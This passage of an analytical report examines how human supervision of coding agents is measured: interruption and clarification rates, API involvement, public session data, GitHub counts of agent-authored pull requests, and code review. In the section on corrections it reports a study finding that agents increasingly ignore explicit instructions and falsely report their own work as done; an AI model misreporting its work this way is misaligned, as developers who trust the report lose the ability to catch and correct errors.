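Impatience is a weaker explanation for why experienced users interrupt more. If 17% of interruptions at every experience level were complaints about slow or excessive runs, removing them would leave rates of about 4.2% for less experienced users and 7.5% for experienced ones, the same proportional rise. Impatience could explain much of the difference only if it caused a much larger share of experienced users' interruptions. This is possible, since they may give Claude longer jobs, but Anthropic's breakdown of reasons doesn't separate users by experience.

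Together, these explanations could account for the rise even if none does alone. Anthropic's reading overlaps with the one about missing prompts, because in both, people who used to object before an action now object while the agent is running. The data therefore support the claim that people supervise differently better than any claim about how much they supervise.

### Counting per turn, per session and per action

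The rise from 5% to 9% also depends on counting interruptions per turn. Anthropic's June 2026 study found that a typical session has about four turns, and that each prompt leads to about five actions for novices at a task and 12 for experts. If every turn is equally and independently likely to be interrupted, the rates convert as follows.

| Measure | Newer user | Experienced user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
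| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 | Up 80% |
| Four-turn sessions with at least one interruption | 19% | 31% | Up about 70% |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.75 | Down 25% |

The session figures are calculated as 1 − 0.95⁴ and 1 − 0.91⁴. The last row divides interruptions by actions, so 5 interruptions in 100 turns of 5 actions each is 5 in 500, and 9 interruptions in 100 turns of 12 actions each is 9 in 1,200.

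The last row is only an illustration, because the interruption rates group people by number of sessions, while the action counts group them by expertise in the task. Interruptions also probably cluster in sessions that go badly, which would mean that fewer sessions have any than the table suggests.

Still, the same behaviour can look like more supervision or less, depending on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. At the rates in the table, the newer user would need 12 turns for a job of 60 actions and would interrupt 0.6 times on average, while the experienced user would need five turns and interrupt 0.45 times. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but lets more actions pass between interruptions.

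The count per action is more useful for judging how far a mistake might spread, and the count per turn for judging how often developers have to correct an agent. Neither measures how much people watch without intervening. If two developers follow their agents equally closely but only one agent tries to make a wrong change, only that agent's developer has a reason to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore fall as agents improve, even if people watch just as carefully.

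### When Claude stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more as tasks became more complex, but its clarification questions increased faster. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

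Claude's reasons for stopping differ in how much judgement they require from the user. In 35% of stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These stops, 59% of the total, called for a decision. In another 21%, Claude asked for diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% it needed a password or some other form of access. For example, the shop's developer has to decide whether Claude should repair last month's exports as well, but only has to find the database password if Claude asks for it.

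Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, since it asks more questions on complex tasks. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. The complexity labels could also contribute to the pattern if the model that assigns them rates sessions as more complex because they contain many questions.

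Clarification stops count as human involvement, but the agent decides when they happen. If a company trained its model to make more assumptions, people would answer fewer questions without having chosen to be less involved. A more cautious model could make its users appear to supervise more closely.

### Human involvement in API tool calls

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its API. It had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of all the calls. The share was 87% for calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler.

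Anthropic gives two likely reasons for the gap. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who allow agents more independence. Anthropic can't test the second reason on the API because it can't directly measure how long people there have used the tools.

Anthropic describes these percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found a person where there was none. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved. Many transcripts contain text written by a person who wasn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. If such transcripts are more common among simple tasks, the error would also exaggerate the gap between 87% and 67%.

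The bound applies only to human involvement while the agent is working, since Anthropic can't see whether someone later reviews the result in the customer's own software. The figures also cover work other than programming, since only about half of the calls were for software engineering.

Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. If nine jobs make two calls each with a person involved in all of them, and one job makes 82 calls with nobody involved, a person takes part in 90% of the jobs but only 18% of the calls. The 73% is therefore an estimate of the share of tool calls that involve a person, and the share of jobs could be quite different.

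### Interventions by Anthropic's own staff

Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell 39%, from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, as the staff gained four months of experience. This seems to contradict the finding that experience brings more interruptions.

The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. If 9% of turns were interrupted, a session would need about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions, but the typical session in Anthropic's later study had about four turns. Either the staff's sessions were extremely long, or "interventions" includes more than interruptions, perhaps corrections sent after Claude had finished a turn.

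The number of turns in a session can also change when each prompt leads to more work. If the average session had shrunk from ten turns to six between August and December, interventions per turn would have stayed at about 55%. The fall in interventions per session could therefore be due to shorter sessions, better models or less attentive users, and only less attention would mean weaker supervision.

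### An outside check from public sessions

Almost all the figures so far come from Anthropic, which also sells the product. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent comparison. Its public dataset contained almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories in September 2026. The users had installed an open-source tool from Entire.io that logs agent sessions and links them to commits, and had chosen to publish the logs on GitHub.

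People who publish their sessions are early adopters who work in public, not typical developers. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset contains no private company code. It also misses some failures, because a session leaves no log if the user abandons the agent's work without committing anything.

Baumann and colleagues measured stops and corrections only in Claude Code sessions, to allow comparison with Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and Claude asked for clarification in about 3%.

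The interruption rate in SWE-chat is close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, although early adopters of a logging tool are unlikely to be new to coding agents. Shorter turns may be part of the reason, since they gave users less time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data.

Anthropic reported the opposite order of the two rates for complex tasks, and Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. Their published example of a clarification stop uses a Claude Code tool that presents the user with options. If they counted only uses of this tool, they missed questions that Claude typed as ordinary text. Anthropic's categories look broader, since they include requests for test results and passwords. The mix of tasks may also differ. Across all agents in SWE-chat, the agent asked questions in 6.8% of turns that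 followed a request to write or change code, compared with 2.7% of turns that followed a request to explain or test it.

SWE-chat also reports that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although such actions make up only 0.1% of the total. So roughly one interruption in seven is closer to rejecting a proposal than to stopping an agent in the middle of its work. This fits Anthropic's later finding that users reject 39% of plans. An interruption rate therefore partly measures how people review plans.

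### Corrections after the agent has finished

Most corrections in SWE-chat came after the agent had stopped. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something didn't work. Adding interruptions brings the total to 50.2%, so they were only about 9% of the visible objections. The interruption rate therefore misses supervision such as a developer waiting for the O'Brien repair to finish and then typing "you dropped the apostrophe".

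The 45.7% is a rough estimate. A small language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If all its errors went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as 67%, though some errors probably cancel out. The two human annotators agreed 94% of the time, so the category is reasonably clear. But it is also broad, because a user who changes the requirements halfway through counts as pushing back even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked for.

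The rates of interruptions, questions and pushback stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026. Over roughly the same period, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50% of the dataset. Developers wrote less of the code themselves but objected to the agent's work about as often per turn. This is some of the best evidence that developers can shift from writing code to correcting it, at least among those who publish their sessions. However, the users also changed as the dataset grew, so the steady averages could hide changes in individual habits.

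In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the overall rate of breakdowns between developers and agents fell over time, but that violations of explicit instructions and false reports by the agent about its own work made up a growing share. They studied 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from an early version of SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had exported to public GitHub repositories. They used a language model to identify 16,118 breakdowns, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

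A developer who believes an agent's false report has no reason to object. If the agent wrongly reports that every name now exports correctly and the developer doesn't check, the session contains no correction. A falling rate of visible breakdowns could therefore mean that agents are improving or that developers are checking less.

Tang and colleagues also report that only 9% of breakdowns had a visible resolution, and that 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. About one breakdown in 12 was therefore visibly resolved after an explicit correction. The 91% doesn't show that agents rarely fix their own mistakes, because the study counts a breakdown only if the developer objected, which leaves out most mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired by itself.

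People can also correct an agent without typing anything, by leaving some of its code out of a commit, and transcripts alone would not show this. Baumann and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what users committed and found that users left out about 30% of the lines. Some of this was probably temporary code that nobody meant to keep. The researchers inspected 100 of these deletions by hand, and 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form, so the users had mostly discarded the code rather than moved it.

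More back-and-forth doesn't necessarily mean the work is going badly. Cursor reports that in June 2026 about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents, which work in the background, led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Developers merged 59% of the pull requests from the longer conversations, only eight percentage points lower than the 67% for one-turn conversations. The longer conversations may have involved more important work that people didn't want to abandon, or the follow-up messages may have made the work usable. Many one-turn conversations may also have been questions that never needed a pull request.

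### What experienced developers accept

Work experience seems to have a different effect from experience with the tool. An earlier study by Sarkar covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study, each additional 6.6 years of work experience came with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With the older autocomplete features, less experienced developers accepted more.

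The findings of more acceptance and more interruption are compatible, partly because the studies measure experience differently. Sarkar uses years of work and Anthropic uses sessions with Claude Code, and a developer can be high on one and low on the other. The same developer can also do more of both, since someone who stops bad runs early will have better code to judge at the end and will probably accept more of it.

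Sarkar's analysis of 77,024 messages suggests that how developers instruct an agent also matters, since those who planned first had higher acceptance rates. With each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before implementation and 0.8 points less likely to ask for an explanation of code. The differences are small, and nearly two thirds of first messages still asked the agent to implement something, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Sarkar interprets the pattern as a shift from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents".

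Higher acceptance could also mean that experienced developers check less. If they were letting more bad code through, reverts of merged changes should become more common. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports no significant change in revert rates in the six months after the agent became Cursor's default, although merges rose by 39%. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since the comparison covered 24 organisations with access to Cursor and eight without, and did not isolate experienced developers. Some faults also take longer than six months to surface, especially if they affect very few customers.

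## Counting agent-authored pull requests on GitHub

Code from an agent often ends up in a pull request, and outsiders can count the public ones, but their counts vary widely. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), found that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft. In late November, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of coding agents, found a public sign of an agent on 17.8% of the pull requests it sampled. Agents clearly write far more of the code on GitHub than they did in early 2025, but their measured share depends heavily on the counting method and doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the work.

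### Five signs of an agent

Researchers look for traces of agents in the accounts, branches, commits and descriptions of pull requests, and in the project's own files.

| Sign | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` opens the pull request | Agents that work under the developer's own name | Changes that a person added to the bot's pull request |
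| Branch name | `codex/fix-export` | Branches that the user renamed | A person's own branch with the same prefix, such as `cursor/` for work on a text cursor |
| Co-author line in a commit | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Commits whose author switched the line off | Commits that a person mostly wrote |
| Text in the description | "Generated with Claude Code" | Descriptions that the user rewrote | Pull requests that only quote the phrase |
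| Configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | Developers who use an agent without adding such a file | Projects that set an agent up and hardly used it |

A bot account is a very reliable sign of an agent's work, but some agents seldom use one. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, checked samples by hand and found that every exact match on a bot account was correct. Claude Code, however, normally commits under the developer's name and lists itself as co-author. In data up to autumn 2025, a search for Claude's own account found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that the researchers could identify. They found the rest from text in the commit messages. An author name in a commit is also text that anyone can enter, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, notes that its rule doesn't check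 such names against GitHub's accounts.

Most studies combine several signs to identify agents' pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch name, for Devin by bot account, and for Claude Code by the co-author phrase in the pull request's text. For Copilot they also had to check the account name, and they set start dates to exclude unrelated pull requests. Branch-name rules can also miss agents' pull requests. Codex users can change the default prefix, as Robbes and colleagues point out. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a branch with an ordinary human name may also be an agent's branch that a developer continued on their own machine.

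Co-author lines can disappear when a project merges a pull request. Many projects use a *squash merge*, which combines the pull request's commits into one with a new message. *Agents on the Patch Path* notes that whether the co-author line survives depends on how the new message is put together. Suppose Claude Code makes three commits for the O'Brien fix, each with its co-author line, and the developer squashes them under the message "Fix export of names with apostrophes". If the new message leaves out the co-author line, the project's main history won't show that an agent took part.

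Software companies also change their default settings for crediting agents. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that the default for adding Copilot as a co-author in the VS Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A chart of Copilot's co-author lines over those months would partly reflect these changes. According to Amplifying, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring. Most of that increase came from new labelling rather than additional work.

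Text rules can wrongly count a quotation as a signature, for instance when one agent's comment repeats another's. This seems rare. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, only 98 of about 4.1 million review entries matched more than one agent, usually for this reason.

A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not how much work the agent did. Khosravani and Mockus found that 63.6% of projects with Claude's configuration files also had Claude commits from around the same time. In the other projects, developers may have committed Claude's work without its signature, or hardly used Claude at all.

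The rules miss much more than they wrongly include. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, manual checks by Robbes and colleagues found false positives in only 0.25% to 2% of cases, depending on the kind of trace. But 12 of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks leave no public sign it can detect. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in a widely used dataset. The check found an explicit agent identifier in 5.0% of them.

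### Looking for unsigned work

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether agents' code can be recognised by its style, without a signature. They used 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and history), hid the signatures, and trained several detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be agent-written about 86% of the time.

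Agents had signed only about 6% of the commits in the test, so even a modest error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. At realistic settings, at most a third of the commits that a detector flagged had an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, but nobody can check. The detectors also relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, rather than the code. The median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10, a difference that Anthropic could remove with a small change to the product.

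One case in the same study shows how hard it can be to settle authorship. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it probably AI-generated. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The pull request had no agent signature, so a dataset that relies on signatures would count its commits as human-written.

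### Pull requests and commits reveal different agents

Ranking the agents by number of commits gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by number of pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit data with AIDev, a public dataset of agent-authored pull requests that Li and colleagues built with the search rules above.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev, to July 2025 | Commits, to autumn 2025 |
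|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The commit data cover a few more months, but this explains little of the difference. Even over the same period, the pull-request search missed 79% of the repositories with commits from Claude Code. The commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with a Codex pull request. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how developers use the products: Codex mostly worked in the cloud, on pull requests that projects then squashed, while Claude Code signed commits directly.

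The kind of work agents appear to do also depends on whether one counts pull requests or commits. Devin leaves plenty of traces in both, but new features made up 45% of its pull requests that had a recognisable type and only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits.

### The main counts

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe the AIDev dataset in *AIDev*. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) uses part of the dataset to study individual projects. Robbes and colleagues count projects with at least one trace of an agent, rather than pull requests. They repeated the count on recently created projects in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild* is a dashboard that sorts all public pull requests created since 15 May 2025.

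| Source | Period of the data | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | To 1 August 2025 | Public pull requests by five agents | 932,791 in 116,211 repositories |
| Raida | May to July 2025 | Pull requests by three agents in popular repositories | 25,264 in 2,361 repositories |
| Robbes and colleagues | To 21 February 2026 | Established public projects with any trace of an agent | 22.2–28.7% of 128,018 |
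| Robbes and colleagues | To early April 2026 | New public projects with any trace of an agent | 71.8–76.2% of 12,794 |
| LogicStar | From 15 May 2025 | Public pull requests by ten agents | About 2.9 million of 37.5 million |
| Amplifying | To 31 October 2026 | Sampled public pull requests | 21% of 1,805 |
| Amplifying | To 29 November 2026 | Sampled public pull requests | 17.8% of 1,990 |
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | September 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub | Over 40%, or 110 million |

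The AIDev total covers only pull requests from agents, so it can't show what share of all pull requests they made. Codex, then in its first months, produced 87% of the total. Only 33,596 of the pull requests, under 4%, were in repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The rest were in projects that few people follow, many of which may be experiments or personal tools.

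### A few heavy users

Raida's study was published in July 2026 but uses AIDev data from the summer of 2025, so it is neither current nor independent of the larger dataset. It still shows how unevenly agents' work was spread across repositories. The median repository had one or two agent-authored pull requests in three months, while the average was nearly 11. Small projects, with one to five contributors, averaged about 50. Most of those projects had very few, so a handful must have had hundreds.

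Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-authored pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in the previous three years. Those three days would add 164 to a count of pull requests but only one to a count of developers or projects. As with the share of code changes in Cursor's data, the agent-authored share of pull requests can therefore rise because of a few heavy users, even if most developers delegate no more than before.

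### Projects with any trace

Robbes and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each project once, but a project with one agent-assisted commit then counts as much as one where agents write nearly everything. In February 2026 they found agent files in 12.08% of projects, and commits or pull requests signed by agents in 11.51% of the others. Together, these give the lower estimate of 22.2% of all projects.

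The higher estimate allows for hidden use. In the newer data, only about 65% of the established projects with agent files had any visible agent commits by April. Robbes and colleagues treat the rest as hidden use and assume it is equally common among projects without agent files. Of those projects, 13.8% had visible agent commits. Dividing that by 0.65 gives about 21%, which raises the overall estimate from 26.5% to 32.9%. This could be too high, because some projects with agent files may never have used the agent, or too low, because developers who keep agent files out of a project may be more likely than others to switch off signatures as well.

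The rise in the share of projects using agents is clearer than the exact share. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), which describes the search rules behind these studies, gives 15–19% for mid-October 2025. The estimate for established projects was 22.2–28.7% in February 2026 and 26.5–32.9% in April. However, this kind of measure can hardly fall, because a project that tried an agent once in 2025 still counts in 2026.

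The share for new projects is more than twice as high, at 71.8–76.2%. Robbes and colleagues selected projects created after 29 August 2025 that had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code by early April. Developers who use agents can reach that size faster, so their projects are probably overrepresented. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools would naturally use agents. Still, developers seem to use agents more heavily within new projects. Among new projects with agent files, 42% showed signs of an agent in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 20% of established ones.

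Horikawa and colleagues tracked Claude Code's share of commits in 1,226 repositories, a measure that can fall as well as rise. Commits with Claude Code's signature rose from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026, as a percentage of those commits plus commits with no sign of AI. The repositories and the search rule stayed the same, so this growth is probably real. But the researchers chose only mature projects that had already received at least one agent-authored pull request, so the percentages may not be typical.

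### One dashboard, two percentages

The agents' share of pull requests depends on whether conventional bots, such as those that update a project's software libraries, are included in the total. The ten agents LogicStar counted opened about 2.9 million of 37.5 million pull requests, or 7.7%. Conventional bots opened 13.7 million, and without them the agents' share is 12.2%. The 12.2% figure is better for comparing agents' output with people's, while 7.7% describes overall traffic on GitHub.

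The totals on LogicStar's dashboard are undated but probably don't include most of the growth of 2026. The dashboard shows 2.1 million pull requests from Codex, while Amplifying counts 5.1 million. It shows only 17,009 from Claude Code because LogicStar's rules, published with the dashboard's source code, count a pull request as Claude's only if Claude is the author of the first commit or the branch name begins with `claude/`. This excludes the usual case, in which a developer is the author and Claude the co-author. Any agent's pull request that fits none of the rules is counted as human.

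### How much a sample of 2,000 can show

Amplifying's share of sampled pull requests fell from 21% at the start of November 2026 to 17.8% at the start of December. If both were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for each share would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of pull requests. That is about ±1.9 percentage points for the first sample and ±1.7 for the second. The margin for the difference would be about ±2.5 points, so a fall of 3.2 points would be slightly more than chance usually produces.

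But according to Amplifying, each batch consists of the 1,000 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, and both editions used two batches, so these aren't simple random samples. Amplifying's other figures imply that a batch covers only a minute or so. In the last full week of October, it counted 1.6 million public pull requests with Claude Code's mark, about a fifth of the total. That makes about 8 million a week, or 800 a minute. If a single script opened 200 marked pull requests during one of those minutes, it could raise the share in a sample of 1,990 by about eight points. The real margin of error is therefore much larger than the formula gives.

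The index's own results vary by more than the formula allows. In Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, the sampled share fell from 32.5% in late September to 21% at the end of October. Amplifying also estimates that 30.1% of all public pull requests in October had an agent's mark, across the 32 programming languages it tracks, which is nine points above the late-October sample. But that estimate relies on search counts, which Amplifying says can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

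The fall in November may still be partly real. In a separate daily series for Claude Code alone, its share of public pull requests fell from 19.8% on 31 October to 17.5% at the end of November. But Claude Code's weekly total rose from 1.6 million to 1.9 million over the same weeks. If both series are right, other public pull requests grew faster than Claude Code's, so the falling share doesn't show that people delegated less.

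Some changes in the index look like measurement errors. Between late October and late November, the weekly count for the Copilot agent fell from 12,025 to 170, and the count for Google's agent Jules fell from 23,134 to 9. Two products from different companies are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month. Amplifying calls Copilot's decline real because it counts bot accounts exactly, but that count would miss Copilot's pull requests if the agent had moved to another account. Codex also briefly seemed to disappear in November 2025, when an earlier signal used to detect it stopped working. The drops in Copilot and Jules don't explain the lower overall share, since together they accounted for less than half a percent of public pull requests.

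### GitHub's own figure

GitHub reports a share of over 40% for September, much higher than any in Amplifying's samples, although the gap is smaller against Amplifying's 32.5% for the same month. One likely reason is that GitHub's figure includes private code. If 110 million pull requests were over 40% of the total, GitHub had up to 275 million in September, while Amplifying's October data imply only about 35 million public ones a month. GitHub's figure must therefore cover mostly private work, which outsiders can't count. This fits an earlier statistic in Heise's *GitHub* that about 82% of the source code on the platform is in private repositories. GitHub may also recognise agents that leave no public sign.

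EconoTimes reports that agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March and that the number they drafted rose roughly sixfold by September. These figures also give a rough estimate of how many pull requests did not begin with an agent's draft. In March, agents drafted about 18 million of 108 million, which leaves 90 million. In September, they drafted 110 million of at most 275 million, which leaves up to 165 million. Even if the agents' share was as high as 45%, the remainder was 134 million. So agents' pull requests seem to have added to everyone else's rather than replaced them, though the remainder may include agents' work that GitHub didn't recognise.

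The claim is that agents write the first draft of these pull requests. The headline in Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, is that agents "start 40% of PRs", which could suggest that they also decide what to work on. The developer at the online shop may have reported the bug, chosen the repair and rewritten half of the agent's code, and the pull request would still count as started by the agent.

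### Cursor's figure about itself

In February 2026, Cursor said its cloud agents had created 35% of the pull requests it merged internally. A later company announcement, reposted by 0dev as *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated*, puts the share at 56%, up from 10% in December.

These figures cover only Cursor, which sells the agents it is counting. Its engineers know the product unusually well and have good reason to use it, so other companies may be far below this level. The figures are still evidence of what is possible, because they come from a commercial codebase and include only work that Cursor decided to keep. But if engineers give agents many small repairs and make the large changes themselves, agents could account for half of the pull requests and much less of the code and effort.

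### What an agent's name on the work leaves out

An agent's signature on a pull request doesn't show how much the developer directed the work. One developer types "export crashes on O'Brien, please fix" and submits whatever comes back. Another spends the afternoon with the agent, rejects its plan to strip the apostrophe, chooses the library, tries the export with a dozen awkward names and asks for two rewrites. Both pull requests have the same co-author line, and each adds one to the count. The second case isn't rare, since users in the public SWE-chat sessions objected to the agent's work in nearly half of their turns.

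A commit can list an agent as co-author even when a person wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus separated these commits from agent-written ones in their manual checks, but most published counts combine the two. Conversely, a developer who hands a whole task to an agent and switches off the agent's signature appears in the data as the only author.

Agents also differ in how much they involve people in opening a pull request. LogicStar explains that Codex creates one only after a person approves, while Copilot opens a draft without asking. Copilot's failed attempts are therefore counted, but a failed Codex attempt that the developer discards never becomes a pull request. Two teams that delegate the same number of tasks could have quite different totals.

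In some products, users who steer the agent more closely produce more agent-authored commits. Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt, according to Amplifying. A user who corrects it ten times therefore leaves about ten agent commits, compared with one for a user who accepts the first result.

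## Who reviews agent-authored pull requests

A developer who stops approving an agent's actions one by one can still check the finished code when it arrives as a pull request. Public records show how often people visibly do this. In projects that receive work from both agents and people, a person comments on about 30% of agent-authored pull requests and about 31% of human-authored ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work are commands to an agent, and the commenter is often the developer who started the agent. Because the records begin with the pull request, they can't show whether developers who turned off approval prompts review more carefully than those who kept them.

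### How often people comment

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests up to the summer of 2025. Its larger sample is all 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any comment from a person.

The second sample allows a fairer comparison, because it covers only repositories with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in the data.

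| | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by agents only | 58% of those | 53% of those |
| Reviewed by people and agents | 34% of those | 22% of those |
| Reviewed by people only | 8% of those | 25% of those |

People took part in 42% of the reviews of agent-authored work (34% plus 8%). Since 71% of these pull requests had a review, about 30% had a recorded human review (0.71 × 0.42). The share for human-authored pull requests is about 31% (0.65 × 0.47). People therefore took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often, but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers of agents' work.

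Human participation was about half as common in the larger sample, at 16%, and the mix of agents may be part of the reason. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, analysed nearly the same pull requests, about two thirds of which came from OpenAI's agent, Codex. They found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged or closed with no recorded review step, compared with 34.6% of Cursor's. Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, so some users may have read the code before GitHub's record began.

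Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it. If a maintainer studies every line of the O'Brien fix and merges it without commenting, it still counts as unreviewed. The 30% is therefore a minimum for the share of pull requests a person looked at, and the true figure could be far higher.

### What people write

A rule-based classifier sorted the human comments and was right about 96.5% of the 800 that the researchers checked by hand. Commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests and fewer than 2% on human-authored ones. Another 9% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests were addressed to other automated tools.

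The rest count as human review, a broad category that includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). Even with this broad definition, Duma and colleagues' counts imply only about 43 such comments per 100 agent-authored pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human-authored ones, although people took part in a similar share of both.

A command can still come from careful reading, but the category also includes commands that required little. A developer who tells Copilot to keep the apostrophe in O'Brien must have noticed that it was missing, whereas one who writes "fix the tests" may have seen only that the pull request was marked as failing.

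Some comments clearly draw on knowledge of the project. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, excluding those by bots and the pull request's author. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. One reviewer told an agent that its documentation should emphasise a different function, already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references.

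### When only an agent reviews

In each group, more than half of the reviewed pull requests had only agents as reviewers, so agent review was already routine by mid-2025, whoever wrote the code. Project settings often trigger these reviews. In July 2026, turning on GitHub's Code Quality product also made Copilot review every pull request to a project's main branch. GitHub (2026) reversed this in August after users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice. Such defaults can raise the count of agent reviews without anyone deciding to replace a human reviewer.

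Agent review can also come before human review. At the internet company Cloudflare, up to seven specialised AI reviewers make a first pass over every pull request. We can therefore infer little about supervision from a record of an agent's review unless we also know whether a person reviewed the code.

If no person reviewed a pull request, an agent's review is a fairly weak substitute. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 public projects. About 86% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. Developers may have read and rejected many of the agents' other suggestions, so the low rate may partly reflect the quality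 of those suggestions.

Agents' reviews of agents' code are also often not independent. In 94% of the 928 conversations with such reviews, the reviewing agent had written the code itself. An agent that strips apostrophes from names when writing an export may well accept that choice when reviewing the code.

### The author and the reviewer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) separates a pull request's author from everybody else, whereas Duma and colleagues only separate people from agents. Most of the paper builds a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, but it starts with a study of GitHub data. The study sampled 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars that had received pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved 2,860 of them, with pull requests up to February 2026.

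Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by which people took part in the review thread. In an "author-only" review, the pull request's author is the only person in the thread, with or without a bot. The table averages the projects' shares so that a few large projects don't dominate.

| People in the review thread | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
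| The author only | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who started the agent counts as the author, someone else took part in about 25% of agent-authored pull requests, compared with 48% of human-authored ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if the agent counts as the author. The developer then becomes an independent reviewer, and the share for agent-authored pull requests rises to about 66%.

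The delegating developer's comments should count when measuring whether that developer came back to check the work, but not when measuring whether a second person saw the code. Authors grouped under the author-only label also differ in how well they already know the code. Someone who wrote the export fix by hand has already thought about every line, while someone who delegated it may be reading the code for the first time, or may only be answering a bot.

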